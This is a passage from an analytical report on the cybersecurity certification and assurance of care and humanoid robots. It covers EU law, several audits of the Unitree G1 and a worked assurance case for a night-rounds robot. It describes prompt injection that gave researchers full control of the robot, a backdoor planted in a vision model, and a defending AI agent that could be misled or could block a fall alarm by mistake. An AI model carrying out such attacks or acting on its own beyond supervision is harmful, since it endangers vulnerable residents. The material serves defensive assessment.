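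Later law largely addresses the first half of this complaint. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that an attacker can easily turn into a hazard is an unsafe product, and its maker may not sell it. The regulation also covers some harms beyond physical injury. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, a review from the same year, had urged policymakers to look beyond physical safety. Mahler notes that makers must now assess the psychological stress a robot causes.

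The broader view of safety in *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) has had less effect on security, since the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law still cover stolen bedroom video, and the robot's safety assessment does not.

The complaint about certification remains largely valid. European law now requires security but usually does not require an outside body to examine it. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to make certificates mandatory for critical products, and the Act's current list of these includes smartcards, for example, but not care robots. Many medical robots do need assessment by a notified body, but that body works from the few lines on security in a 2017 regulation.

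For robots that work within reach of people who can't defend themselves, the case for compulsory outside testing seems stronger than the case against it, at least for the monitor and the remote controls. Self-assessment is a reasonable policy in some respects, because there are few qualified assessors, small companies would struggle to pay them, and a maker that lies in its declaration risks fines and a recall. It works tolerably well for hazards that are easy to notice, like an overheating battery. But an unnoticed intrusion produces no complaints, so an authority may have no reason to examine the maker's technical file.

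### What existing certificates cover

Two makers of industrial robot arms announced security certificates in 2026. Both cases are known from company announcements, which naturally present the results favourably.

Techman Robot (2026), a Taiwanese maker, announced on 6 October that its TM AI Cobot S Series had obtained certification to IEC 62443-4-2 at security level 2, after an assessment by the testing company DEKRA. These arms have built-in cameras and AI, and Techman links the certificate to "trusted Physical AI deployment". But the standard concerns functions such as logins, data integrity and access control, and Techman mentions no test of the learned model. Level 2 also assumes an attacker with simple means. The certificate is useful evidence that such an attacker would struggle to get into the arm, but it does not show what the vision system would do when shown a misleading object.

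In February 2026 SGS, another testing company, gave the Chinese maker Dobot a "Verification of Conformity" for its CR 30H Series. It covers only the cybersecurity parts of ISO 10218-1:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists cybersecurity requirements among that edition's additions. The assessors looked at threat modelling, access control, communication, protection of settings, ports and software updates, but not at learned behaviour.

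SGS also says its team worked closely with Dobot to find vulnerabilities and refine the design. This probably made the robot more secure, but it means the assessor helped shape the product it was judging. Neither announcement gives a software version or describes any attack the assessors attempted. There is also a separate dispute about how long such a certificate stays accurate after an update.

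No care robot maker appears to have announced a comparable certificate by early October 2026. Some may hold one without advertising it, since no law requires them to publish it. A care home could still ask for one, and should check that it covers the robot itself, because many companies hold security certificates for their offices and management processes.

### The American file for medical devices

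The United States regulates connected medical devices differently. Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied when a maker asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet. The maker must submit a plan for finding and repairing vulnerabilities after the sale, show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them.

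The Parkinson's version of the home assistant would therefore have to include a list of components in its American application. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation doesn't expressly require one, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which does, excludes medical devices. The ordinary version needs a list in Europe, but section 524B does not apply to it in America.

An advantage of the American rule is that officials see the security file before the robot reaches patients. But the FDA reviews documents and does not issue a security certificate, and some low-risk devices never get this review. Section 524B also doesn't mention learned models, so a maker could list every component correctly and still know little about how the largest one, the model, will behave.

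### The four European laws compared

The table applies the four laws to the home assistant and, where the result differs, to the version with the Parkinson's claim.

| Law | When it applies | Evidence | Who examines it | Opacity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Already, but only with the Parkinson's claim | Risk analysis, clinical evaluation, protection against unauthorised access | A notified body | No specific rule |
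| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, protection against corruption, logs of interference | The maker; a notified body if a self-evolving learned system performs a safety function | Partly, through limits on tasks and movement and records of decisions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027; never with the Parkinson's claim | Security risk assessment, component list, repair of vulnerabilities | Usually the maker | Closed components by name only |
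| AI Act, with the Parkinson's claim | From 2 August 2028, unless the same model was on sale earlier | Risk management, documentation, measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs | A notified body, within the medical assessment | Yes, through duties on transparency, logs and oversight |
| AI Act, without the claim | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028, if the system is high-risk | Requirements that the Commission has yet to add | A notified body, if the system is high-risk | Depends on the Commission's text |

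## A humanoid audited repeatedly: the Unitree G1 and the lifetime of a certificate

A certificate describes a robot as it was when an assessor examined it. How long a buyer can rely on it depends on how many flaws the assessor missed and how soon somebody else finds them. The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, provides some evidence on both, because several teams have examined it since 2025. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it weighs about 40 kilograms and costs around $20,000. It isn't a care robot, but it has the cameras, microphones, wireless links and cloud service that a humanoid in a care home would probably also have. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots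 are affordable and easy to buy.

### The audits of 2025

On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the G1's Wi-Fi setup that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of the robot. Every robot used the same secret keys, and the software would run commands hidden in the Wi-Fi details. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, lists the G1, another humanoid and two robot dogs, which all share firmware. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could automatically infect others nearby. They had first contacted Unitree in May. The company stopped replying in July, so they published while the robots were still vulnerable.

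In the same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported a broader audit in *Cybersecurity AI*. According to the longer report behind it, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), they took the robot apart, analysed its files and programs, watched its network traffic, studied its encryption and mapped how its services fit together. They found that the G1 protected its configuration files with the same key in every unit. They broke one of the two layers of this encryption completely and the other partly.

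They also found that the robot sent a report on its battery, joints, orientation and running programs to servers in China every five minutes without telling its owner. A resident would care more about whether it also sent sound and pictures. The researchers saw microphone and camera data moving around inside the robot, along with software for streaming video to a cloud service, but they write that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that any of this data left the robot. Their description of the robot as a "trojan horse" for surveillance goes further than this evidence.

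The paper's traffic figures leave the matter open. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, but traffic to the main server ran at roughly 1 megabit a second. Over five minutes, that would be nearly 40 megabytes, or more than 8,000 times the size of a report. Video, a software update or a brief peak could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. The recording lasted only ten minutes, and a longer one might well have settled the question.

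The researchers then ran an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on the robot's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's cloud and prepared attacks on them. The researchers did not launch the attacks, for ethical reasons, so the exercise does not show that they would have worked. Despite all these findings, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. When comparing it with the rest of the industry, they even credited it with having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own main finding.

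Unitree responded publicly on 29 September, saying that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It is unclear how widely the fixes were installed. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covered an investigation by Benn Jordan that included running commands on a robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. This suggests that some Unitree robots still had a weakness of this kind eight months later, although the dog may have missed an update.

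A third team, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, presented an assessment at a Chaos Computer Club event. A flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained full control through prompt injection, which is giving a language model instructions it should not follow. The language model was therefore a way into the ordinary software, and a maker that adds a talking assistant to a robot adds one too.

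### Laflamme's two vulnerabilities

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published the results of about three months' work on the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 range. He had reconstructed the phone app's code and used a weakness in the firmware's encryption, which earlier researchers had already broken.

He reported two vulnerabilities. One is in the robot's chatbot, which accepts files without properly checking where it saves them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, this flaw has a severity score of 8.7 and could let an attacker on a nearby network run any program with full control. The other, in the Bluetooth set-up function, combined missing authentication with a memory error. Unitree's cloud service made it exploitable by giving a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who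 owned the robot. The servers for DJI's vacuum had failed in a similar way.

Either vulnerability gives an attacker control of the computer that runs the motors, cameras and speakers. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could spy on people, switch off collision detection or plant a backdoor in the robot's vision model. The backdoor is especially troubling for a care home because an intruder could use an ordinary flaw to tamper with a component whose workings are poorly understood. Repairing the flaw later would not remove the backdoor unless the update also replaced the model.

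Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the vulnerabilities on four robots. He also made one G1 attack another automatically, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. How far such an attack would spread through a building is unknown.

Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It repaired the cloud service between 1 July and 6 August and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward, and he praised its cooperation. The repair protected every robot at once because Unitree made it on its own servers. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that the attack remained possible for anyone who already had a robot's key or an account linked to that robot. Someone who had collected keys before July could therefore still have been a threat.

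The remaining repairs needed new firmware, and the day after publication nobody had verified a version that contained them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. The G1's owners therefore lack the evidence that temi's owners got when McAfee repeated its attacks after the repair.

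Both the 2025 and the 2026 audits found serious flaws in the Wi-Fi set-up function. Unitree seems to have replaced the shared Bluetooth key with one for each robot, which was an improvement. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes a set-up script that still handled external text unsafely. If a maker repairs only the reported flaw and doesn't review the surrounding code, the next auditor will probably find a similar flaw.

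### Estimating how many flaws remain

Comparing two audits of the same robot can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in the next catch indicates how much of the population the first catch contained.

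Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 12 flaws in a robot. Another team finds 10, and 4 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, then its 10 flaws are a third of the total:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 flaws, so about 12 remain unknown. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same two teams.

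| Flaws found by both teams | Estimated total | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

With numbers this small, the estimated number of unknown flaws could almost double depending on whether two reports are judged to describe the same flaw. The estimate of 30 is useful mainly as a sign that 18 is probably not the full count.

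It is also likely to be too low, because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the robot has 56 flaws, 16 easy to find and 40 hard. Each team finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, or 12 in all. On average, their findings will overlap on 4 easy flaws and 0.4 hard ones. The formula then gives (12 × 12) / 4.4, or about 33, which is 23 below the true number. Teams that use the same tools and start in the same places keep finding the same easy flaws, which makes their searches seem more thorough than they were.

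The estimate leaves out any flaw that neither method could find. If both teams examine the Bluetooth link and the app but neither can see the code on the maker's servers, the estimate omits flaws in that code. It also omits a backdoor in a learned model if neither team looks for one. But if the teams deliberately divide the robot between them, their findings will have little overlap, and the formula will give too high a total.

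The published audits of the G1 don't allow a real estimate of how much auditors tend to miss. Laflamme tested newer firmware, after Unitree said it was repairing the 2025 flaws, so he could not have rediscovered any that were already fixed. He also built on other people's work. A maker could get a usable figure by hiring two teams with different methods, giving them the same version of the software and keeping their results apart until both had finished. This would cost twice as much as one audit, but a single clean report cannot provide that figure.

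The number of unknown flaws also affects the decision about whether to connect a robot. In the earlier invented example, a care home should isolate its robot if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 10%. Suppose that the 12 unknown flaws each have a 1% chance that somebody will find and use them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

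which is just above the limit. If searching for flaws became cheaper and the chance for each rose to 5%, the total would rise to 46%, even though nobody had touched the robot.

### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed vulnerabilities in robots, drones and the AI software they run on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 255 records on robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or relying on a user's action. Only 127 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this is its own analysis and that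 nobody has proved such attacks.

The gap in repairs is probably the most important of these results for a care home, although it may be smaller than it looks. Where a record has no confirmed evidence of a fix, the maker may have quietly repaired the flaw or, as with Laflamme's, released new firmware that nobody has tested, but a buyer can't rely on an unconfirmed repair.

VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, also sells risk assessments and continuous monitoring for robots, according to its announcement with California Robotics. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, says that researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the community's village, its area at such events. VicOne is also one of the bodies that assign official numbers to robot vulnerabilities, work covered by its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The company therefore has an interest in how alarming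 the database's figures sound. This doesn't make the figures wrong, since the database is open and others can check the records. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier collection that was also run by a company selling robot security.

A list of disclosed flaws cannot show how often criminals attack robots. A flaw is recorded because somebody looked for it and published it, whether or not anyone ever exploited it. In its announcement of a DEF CON contest, VicOne counted more than 20 public cases over 18 months, but that figure combines incidents with vulnerability disclosures, so it doesn't show how many were attacks either.

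The records are also a poor guide to which robots are safest. A popular, cheap humanoid accumulates records because researchers examine it, while a lifting aid that nobody has examined has none. A manager who chose the robot with the fewest records could easily pick the one with the most undiscovered flaws.

### How a certificate can go stale

In July 2026, the founder of Alias Robotics argued against one-time certificates in *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026). The paper argues that AI agents can make a product's flaws much cheaper to find, so a certified product can become insecure without changing.

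He criticizes the Cyber Resilience Act, which he thinks rests on four assumptions. The first is that finding flaws takes scarce, skilled people. The second is that the flaws known on the day of sale are a fair guide to those attackers could find soon afterwards. The third is that attacks are rare enough to notice, and the fourth is that repairs keep up with discoveries.

Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the act can still work if the first assumption fails. If agents report far more flaws, makers can repair the most dangerous ones first and document their reasons. He believes the act cannot work if the other three fail. An assessor might correctly certify that a robot has no known exploitable flaws, and an agent might find one the following week for around $100. The act requires a new assessment if the maker substantially modifies the robot, but not if somebody else releases a better hacking tool.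 A buyer would then be wrong to rely on the certificate, even though it accurately described the assessment.

#### What AI agents can find

The strength of this argument depends on how good the agents are. Mayoral-Vilches cites a DARPA competition in August 2025 in which automated systems found 86% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, plus 18 real, previously unknown ones, at about $152 a task. On two harder tests from 2025, the best systems succeeded at about 13% and 20% of tasks involving real vulnerabilities. He predicted that such scores would rise considerably before December 2027.

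Newer results suggest that he was right about the direction. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had found 11 of 21 known flaws when given the code without hints. These were logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing and which older automated tools struggle to find. The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores because the flaws were different, and Claude may have seen accounts of some of them in training. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting good results because it sells Claude.

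The new flaws Claude found are better evidence. They included one in macOS that let any local user take full control of the computer, and more than a hundred in a part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs are safe to run. The Linux flaws also matter for formal verification, because an error in a checking program can undermine the guarantees engineers draw from it. A proof should still remain reliable for longer than a test report, but its assumptions and tools need re-examining too.

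Vulnerabilities are easier to find in the Linux kernel, whose code is open to inspection, than in a robot with closed firmware. The closest evidence for robots comes from Alias Robotics itself, whose AI-assisted research found 38 vulnerabilities in a Hookii robotic lawn mower.

Mayoral-Vilches also uses data on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure. Among flaws with a known exploit, the median delay fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. He acknowledges that most of the fall happened before capable agents existed, so they can't have caused most of it, and that the figures leave out the vast majority of flaws, which nobody exploited. In the same data, the share of all disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell from about 1.5% to under 1%, which fits poorly with his claim that attacks are becoming a constant background. A maker may have very little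 time to repair a flaw that attackers exploit, but they exploit only a small share of flaws.

### A defending agent on two robots

Mayoral-Vilches proposes using AI agents to defend robots against attacks by other AI agents. He reports trials in which an AI agent tried to compromise a G1 and the Hookii mower, first when they were unprotected and then when they were protected by a product called the Robot Immune System. The product combines a firewall, stricter settings and activity logs with an AI agent that watches for intrusions and responds to them.

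| Robot | Attack objectives completed without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 79% | 14% |
| Hookii lawn mower | 75% | 8% |

With the defence running, no attack gained full control of the G1 or overrode the mower's safety functions. The G1 kept working and the mower stopped safely.

Alias Robotics sells the Robot Immune System and ran these trials itself. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or a full list of the objectives, so a reader can't tell how uncertain the percentages are or how serious the remaining 14% was. It also doesn't state whether the attacking agent could adapt to the defence, as a determined human attacker would.

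The most important omission is a trial with the firewall and stricter settings but no AI agent. Without one, nobody can tell how much the agent contributed. According to the paper, the defence on the G1 replaced the keys that every robot shared, and on the mower it closed a service that had no authentication. These are ordinary repairs that the makers could have shipped in an update, making the robots safer without a defending agent.

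The trials also don't test the claim about certificates. Mayoral-Vilches describes the undefended robots as complying with the act, but the act's main duties did not yet apply, and he and others had published the G1's weakness in 2025. A maker could hardly claim that a robot with a well-known, unrepaired flaw had no known exploitable vulnerabilities. A better test would be to leave a robot that had passed a careful assessment unchanged for a year, then see what a new agent could find.

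His other evidence is more mixed. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defenders repaired 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. He calls this an equilibrium, but there could equally have been too few contests to show which side was ahead. In a separate study, defending agents cut the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%, depending on the set-up, so a care home would want to know what to expect from its own.

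### Updates, or a certificate that must be renewed

A defender of the Cyber Resilience Act could reply that nobody should read its mark as a promise that a robot will stay secure on its own, because the maker has to keep testing and updating it throughout the support period. If an agent finds a new flaw in the second year, the act already requires the maker to deal with it. The maker can use the same agents to search for flaws before attackers do, with the advantage of having the source code.

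This is a good reply as long as repairs are quick. Unitree took about two months to repair its server and released new firmware roughly a month later. That was respectable, but it would be too slow if attackers were exploiting the flaw within days. Repairs on a maker's servers can take effect without any help from owners, as when SharkNinja repaired a serious flaw in its robot vacuums in July 2026. Firmware is harder to repair, because an update might interrupt a robot in the middle of a task, and a rushed one could introduce a fault of its own. Making updates compulsory would close old holes sooner, but robots would less often be running the version that the assessor had examined.

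Mayoral-Vilches would instead make certification continuous. The certificate would state that an AI agent keeps testing the robot against current attack methods and feeds its findings into repairs. He also suggests reopening an assessment when attackers' abilities change substantially, and measuring products against a published description of what attackers can do.

The weakest part of this plan for a care robot is the defending agent. It would be another opaque component, with the power to change keys, block connections and stop the machine. An attacker who misled it might not need to defeat the robot's other protections. It could also do harm by mistake, such as by blocking a fall alarm that it took for suspicious traffic. Stopping is a safe response for a lawn mower, but not for a robot that is lifting somebody. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the agent creates new openings for attack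 and expects people to supervise it, but a care home may have no one able to do that at night.

A maker could keep most of the benefit by running the agents away from the robot. Independent testers would use them to attack a copy of the current software every few months, and again whenever a much better tool appeared. Engineers would review the results before changing anything in residents' rooms. An agent on the robot could raise an alert but could not control the motors or the alarm that calls the nurses. This arrangement would respond more slowly to an attack in progress, so a runtime monitor's fixed limits would still have to prevent the worst injuries.

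The certificate would then carry a software version and an expiry date, like the inspection label on a hoist. The renewal rules would also need to cover cases where the maker goes bankrupt or the testers find a flaw that nobody can repair quickly. A resident may by then depend on the robot, so if the certificate lapses, the home should reconsider which functions and connections are still acceptable rather than simply switch it off.

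## Building an assurance case for a robot on night rounds

A care home could have a dated certificate, a penetration-test report, a proof about one program and a year of accident-free records, and still not know whether to leave its robot alone with residents at night. Each document supports a different conclusion, and an assurance case sets out in writing how they fit together. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies a key property of a system, such as safety or security.

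An assurance case starts from a *claim*, for example that nobody on the visitors' Wi-Fi can move the robot's arms. The *evidence* might be that testers sent 500 forged commands over that Wi-Fi and the arms never moved. The *argument* explains why this evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the commands included every type the arms accept. A *defeater* is anything that would invalidate this reasoning. For example, the arms might accept a maintenance command the testers didn't know about, or the maker might have changed the software since the test. Whoever writes the case answers each defeater with more evidence or lists it as open. Buyers should be suspicious of a case with no open defeaters, because the maker may not have looked for any.

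### The robot and the claim

In this section's invented example, a care home has 40 residents, some with dementia, and two carers on duty from 10 pm to 7 am. Its robot has wheels, a laser scanner, a camera and two padded arms. Every hour it looks into each room, where a neural network (the fall recogniser) checks whether somebody is on the floor. If a resident wants to get up, the robot latches onto the bed frame, puts its arms under the resident's arms and helps them stand. Another network, trained on demonstrations, controls the robot's arms. A verified microkernel keeps the two networks in separate compartments, and a runtime monitor is the only program that can send commands to the motors.

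The maker wants to claim that no outsider can make the robot injure a resident or suppress an alarm. No evidence could establish this, because "no outsider" includes a foreign intelligence agency with ten years to spare. Xinyu Yang, Tianxing Chen and colleagues recommend in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) that the top claim should specify the software version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. A version that evidence could support is:

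*While the robot runs version 4.2 in this building, an outsider who owns the same model, can join the home's Wi-Fi and can walk in as a visitor cannot make it strike, drop or trap a resident, or delay an alarm by more than two minutes.*

"Outsider" here includes companies that supplied data or models, since they could have planted a backdoor. It excludes the maker's engineers, the home's staff and anyone who opens the casing. Leaving out the staff is a serious gap, because a dishonest carer may be alone with the robot for hours. The home would need a separate assurance case for that threat.

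The precise wording also leaves out some injuries. A hijacked robot could tell a resident with dementia at three in the morning that her daughter is waiting downstairs. If she gets up and falls, an outsider has used the robot to injure her, but the robot has not struck, dropped or trapped her. The maker could remove most of this risk by limiting the robot's speech at night to a dozen recorded sentences, with an ordinary program choosing which one to play.

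### What the public wants protected

The top claim does not cover privacy either, and the public seems to care about that a great deal. *Security and Privacy in Assistive Robotics* (Marchang et al., UK-RAS Network, 2023) reports a survey of 30 people aged 45 to 90 from in and around Sheffield, who had just attended a demonstration and discussion of care robots. Of these, 29 thought users' privacy should always be protected. If a robot were insecure, 23 would use it reluctantly, as little as possible or not at all. All 30 worried that a robot could make its user a target for theft. Even so, 23 would rather receive at least some services from a robot than from a person.

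These figures are weak evidence about the wider public. Even if the sample had been random, 23 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 59% to 88%. The published counts of men and women add up to 31, so at least one number is wrong. The questions were also leading. For example, people were told that a care robot "will never hurt or harm you" before they were asked whether they would prefer one to a human carer.

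Marchang and colleagues also describe feedback from patients, care workers, doctors and technical experts, but they give no separate figures for each group, so the study can't show whether night carers worry about different things from residents. The survey excluded experts in cybersecurity and AI. Experts instead took part in a workshop of 28 people, where security, privacy and trust were among the biggest concerns, and the discussion shaped the survey questions.

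One written comment is more useful than the percentages. The commenter pointed out that people who need these robots may pay little attention to security because of their medical conditions, so whoever installs the robots should have a duty of care towards these people. An assurance case for this home can't rely on residents to choose good passwords, notice odd behaviour or complain.

### AMLAS and the fall recogniser

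Much of the case concerns learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for assuring them. Each of its six stages produces evidence and provides a template for the argument that uses it. The table applies the six stages to the fall recogniser.

| Stage | What the team does | Example for the fall recogniser |
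|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out from the whole robot's hazards what the component must do | Recognise a resident on the floor in time for a carer to help |
| Requirements | Turns this into measurable performance and robustness | Find 97% of people on the floor, in any posture and by the light of a night lamp |
| Data | Specifies and collects suitable examples | Pictures from the robot's camera height, including people under blankets |
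| Learning | Trains several models, tests them and chooses one | Accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer falls |
| Verification | Tests or proves each requirement, using data that the developers have not seen | Pictures from a different care home |
| Deployment | Tests the component inside the robot and plans for its errors | Run the robot for three months while carers continue their own rounds |

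The method is practical for at least one component of this kind. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, and reports that AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence. A small robot company might struggle to produce that much for each network.

AMLAS is much better suited to accidents than to attacks. Hawkins and colleagues include security requirements only if they affect the safety of the component's output. This is reasonable, and it covers a fall recogniser that someone could blind. For the deployment stage, they list adversarial behaviour among the causes of bad inputs that the team should plan for. But they define robustness as performing well on inputs similar but not identical to the training data, and an attacker can choose an input unlike anything in that data. They also require data to be relevant, complete,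 accurate and balanced, but a poisoned set of pictures could score well on all four.

In one of their own examples, a pedestrian detector is right in only 80% of single frames, so the car goes by the majority over several frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. This works well against random errors, but if a visitor leaves a misleading object in the bedroom, the robot sees it in all five frames and the majority is wrong too.

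The method is harder to apply to the network that steers the arms. An engineer can write down what counts as recognising a fall, but there is no obvious way to measure "raise her comfortably". Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a learned component to do and the requirements they manage to write. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements passed down from the whole robot are correct, so the rest of the assurance case has to justify them.

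### Six supporting claims

The argument for the top claim is that an attacker would have to get past several barriers, that carers would find out if one did, and that the robot would then do the least harmful thing. The table breaks this argument into six claims, two of which need splitting because the evidence for their parts differs so much.

| Claim | Main evidence | Support from present methods |
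|---|---|---|
| **Entry:** an outsider cannot log in or install software | White-box penetration tests by two separate teams, with retests | Fair |
| **Containment:** an outsider who controls a learned model cannot bypass the monitor or block the alarm line | Proofs about the kernel, a checked configuration, and attacks launched from inside the model's compartment | Good |
| **Command limits, driving:** no permitted movement of the wheels can injure a resident | Proof of the stopping rule, with braking measured under bad conditions | Fair |
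| **Command limits, lifting:** no permitted movement of the arms can injure a resident | Proof of the lifting rules, simulation, and trials with weighted dummies | **Poor** |
| **Detection, silence:** carers learn within two minutes if the robot stops reporting | Repeated disconnection tests | Good |
| **Detection, manipulation:** carers learn within two minutes if an outsider is misusing a working robot | Event records and drills | **Poor** |
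| **Recovery:** the robot and the home reach a safe state even if no carer is free for ten minutes | Interrupted lifts, and practice nights without the robot | Fair |
| **Upkeep:** all these claims stay true after updates and new kinds of attack | Repeated tests, new audits and an expiry date | **Poor** |

The case contains no claim that the learned models are free of backdoors, because no current method could support one. The other claims have to hold even if an attacker controls both models.

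The barriers' chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent. Suppose that entry, containment and command limits each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and that an attacker needs all three to fail. With independent failures, the chance of that would be 0.1%. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering failures that have a common cause. Here the common cause could be theft of the secret key the maker uses to sign updates, because the thief could use it to replace the software behind all three barriers. If the chance of this theft is 1% a year, the total is about 1.1%, eleven times the first estimate. Cutting the chance that containment fails from 10% to 1% would then make almost no difference. The maker would do better to store the monitor in memory that no remote update can change.

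#### Entry and containment

Two white-box tests by separate teams, followed by a retest, would give fair support for the entry claim. They could show that the known flaws are fixed, and the overlap between the teams' findings would suggest roughly how many flaws they missed. Another flaw in the maker's servers or a relative's stolen password would defeat the claim. The claim also can't cover attacks through the robot's senses, because a visitor can speak to it or put something in front of its camera without logging in.

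The containment claim has the best support. The HACMS attackers started with full control of the camera program and still couldn't reach the flight controls. Testers could repeat that exercise with the robot's networks. The claim would fail if the robot's processor differed from the one the proofs cover, or if an engineer left open a maintenance connection that bypassed the kernel.

However, a hostile fall recogniser can suppress an alarm from inside its compartment by reporting that a resident on the floor is in bed. The home's separate fall sensor could be a pressure mat beside each bed, wired directly to the nurses' station. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that six British regulatory and assurance bodies at a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 expected tests to demonstrate that a robot's AI and its safety systems are independent. They were discussing inspection robots, but this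 independence seems even more important for a robot that watches over people. The mat would still not detect a resident who falls by the wardrobe, so the assurance case depends partly on the recogniser.

#### Command limits and corroborative verification

When the robot is driving, the monitor can enforce a stopping distance. When it is lifting a resident, the monitor can limit the force, height and speed, but a movement within these limits could still injure someone. For example, raising a resident with a healing hip fracture may hurt her at any speed. The monitor must therefore also block a lift unless the resident's care plan allows it and a carer at the nurses' station has looked at the picture and approved. However, a carer who has approved many harmless lifts may well approve the next one without looking.

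The maker could gather evidence for these rules by *corroborative verification*, which Webster and colleagues developed and which combines proof, simulation and physical trials. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places such as nuclear sites, explains why the three are combined. A proof is precise but may need a simplified model. A physical trial is realistic but can't cover every situation, and simulation lies between the two. Engineers compare the results and investigate any disagreement.

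Suppose a proof establishes that the arms never rise more than 2 centimetres after the monitor triggers a halt, assuming that the brakes act within 0.2 seconds. The simulation gives the same result because its programmer used the same figure. But in a trial with a 100-kilogram dummy, the brakes take 0.6 seconds. When the engineers correct the figure in the model and the simulation, the proof fails, so they lower the permitted speed until it succeeds. Without the trial, they would have relied on a valid proof that did not apply to the real robot.

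As with the models of the Care-O-bot's house, agreement between methods is weaker evidence of security if they all assume accurate sensors, so some of the trials should include forged force readings. The white paper also recommends applying the strongest methods to the most critical components, which in this robot means the monitor. Even a fully verified monitor can't detect whether a resident is dizzy or in pain, which is the main reason the lifting claim has poor support.

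#### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that is supporting a person can't safely just stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alternatives such as holding steady, retreating slowly, setting the load down and handing over to a person. For the night robot, the right response changes several times within a minute.

| What the robot is doing | What could happen if it froze | Safer response |
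|---|---|---|
| Driving along an empty corridor | Very little | Stop |
| Reaching over a resident in bed | The arms could trap or frighten her | Withdraw slowly |
| Holding a half-raised resident | She could slip through the arms | Lower her to the bed |
| Steadying a standing resident | Her legs could give way before a carer came | Hold steady and call a carer, then lower her if nobody comes |

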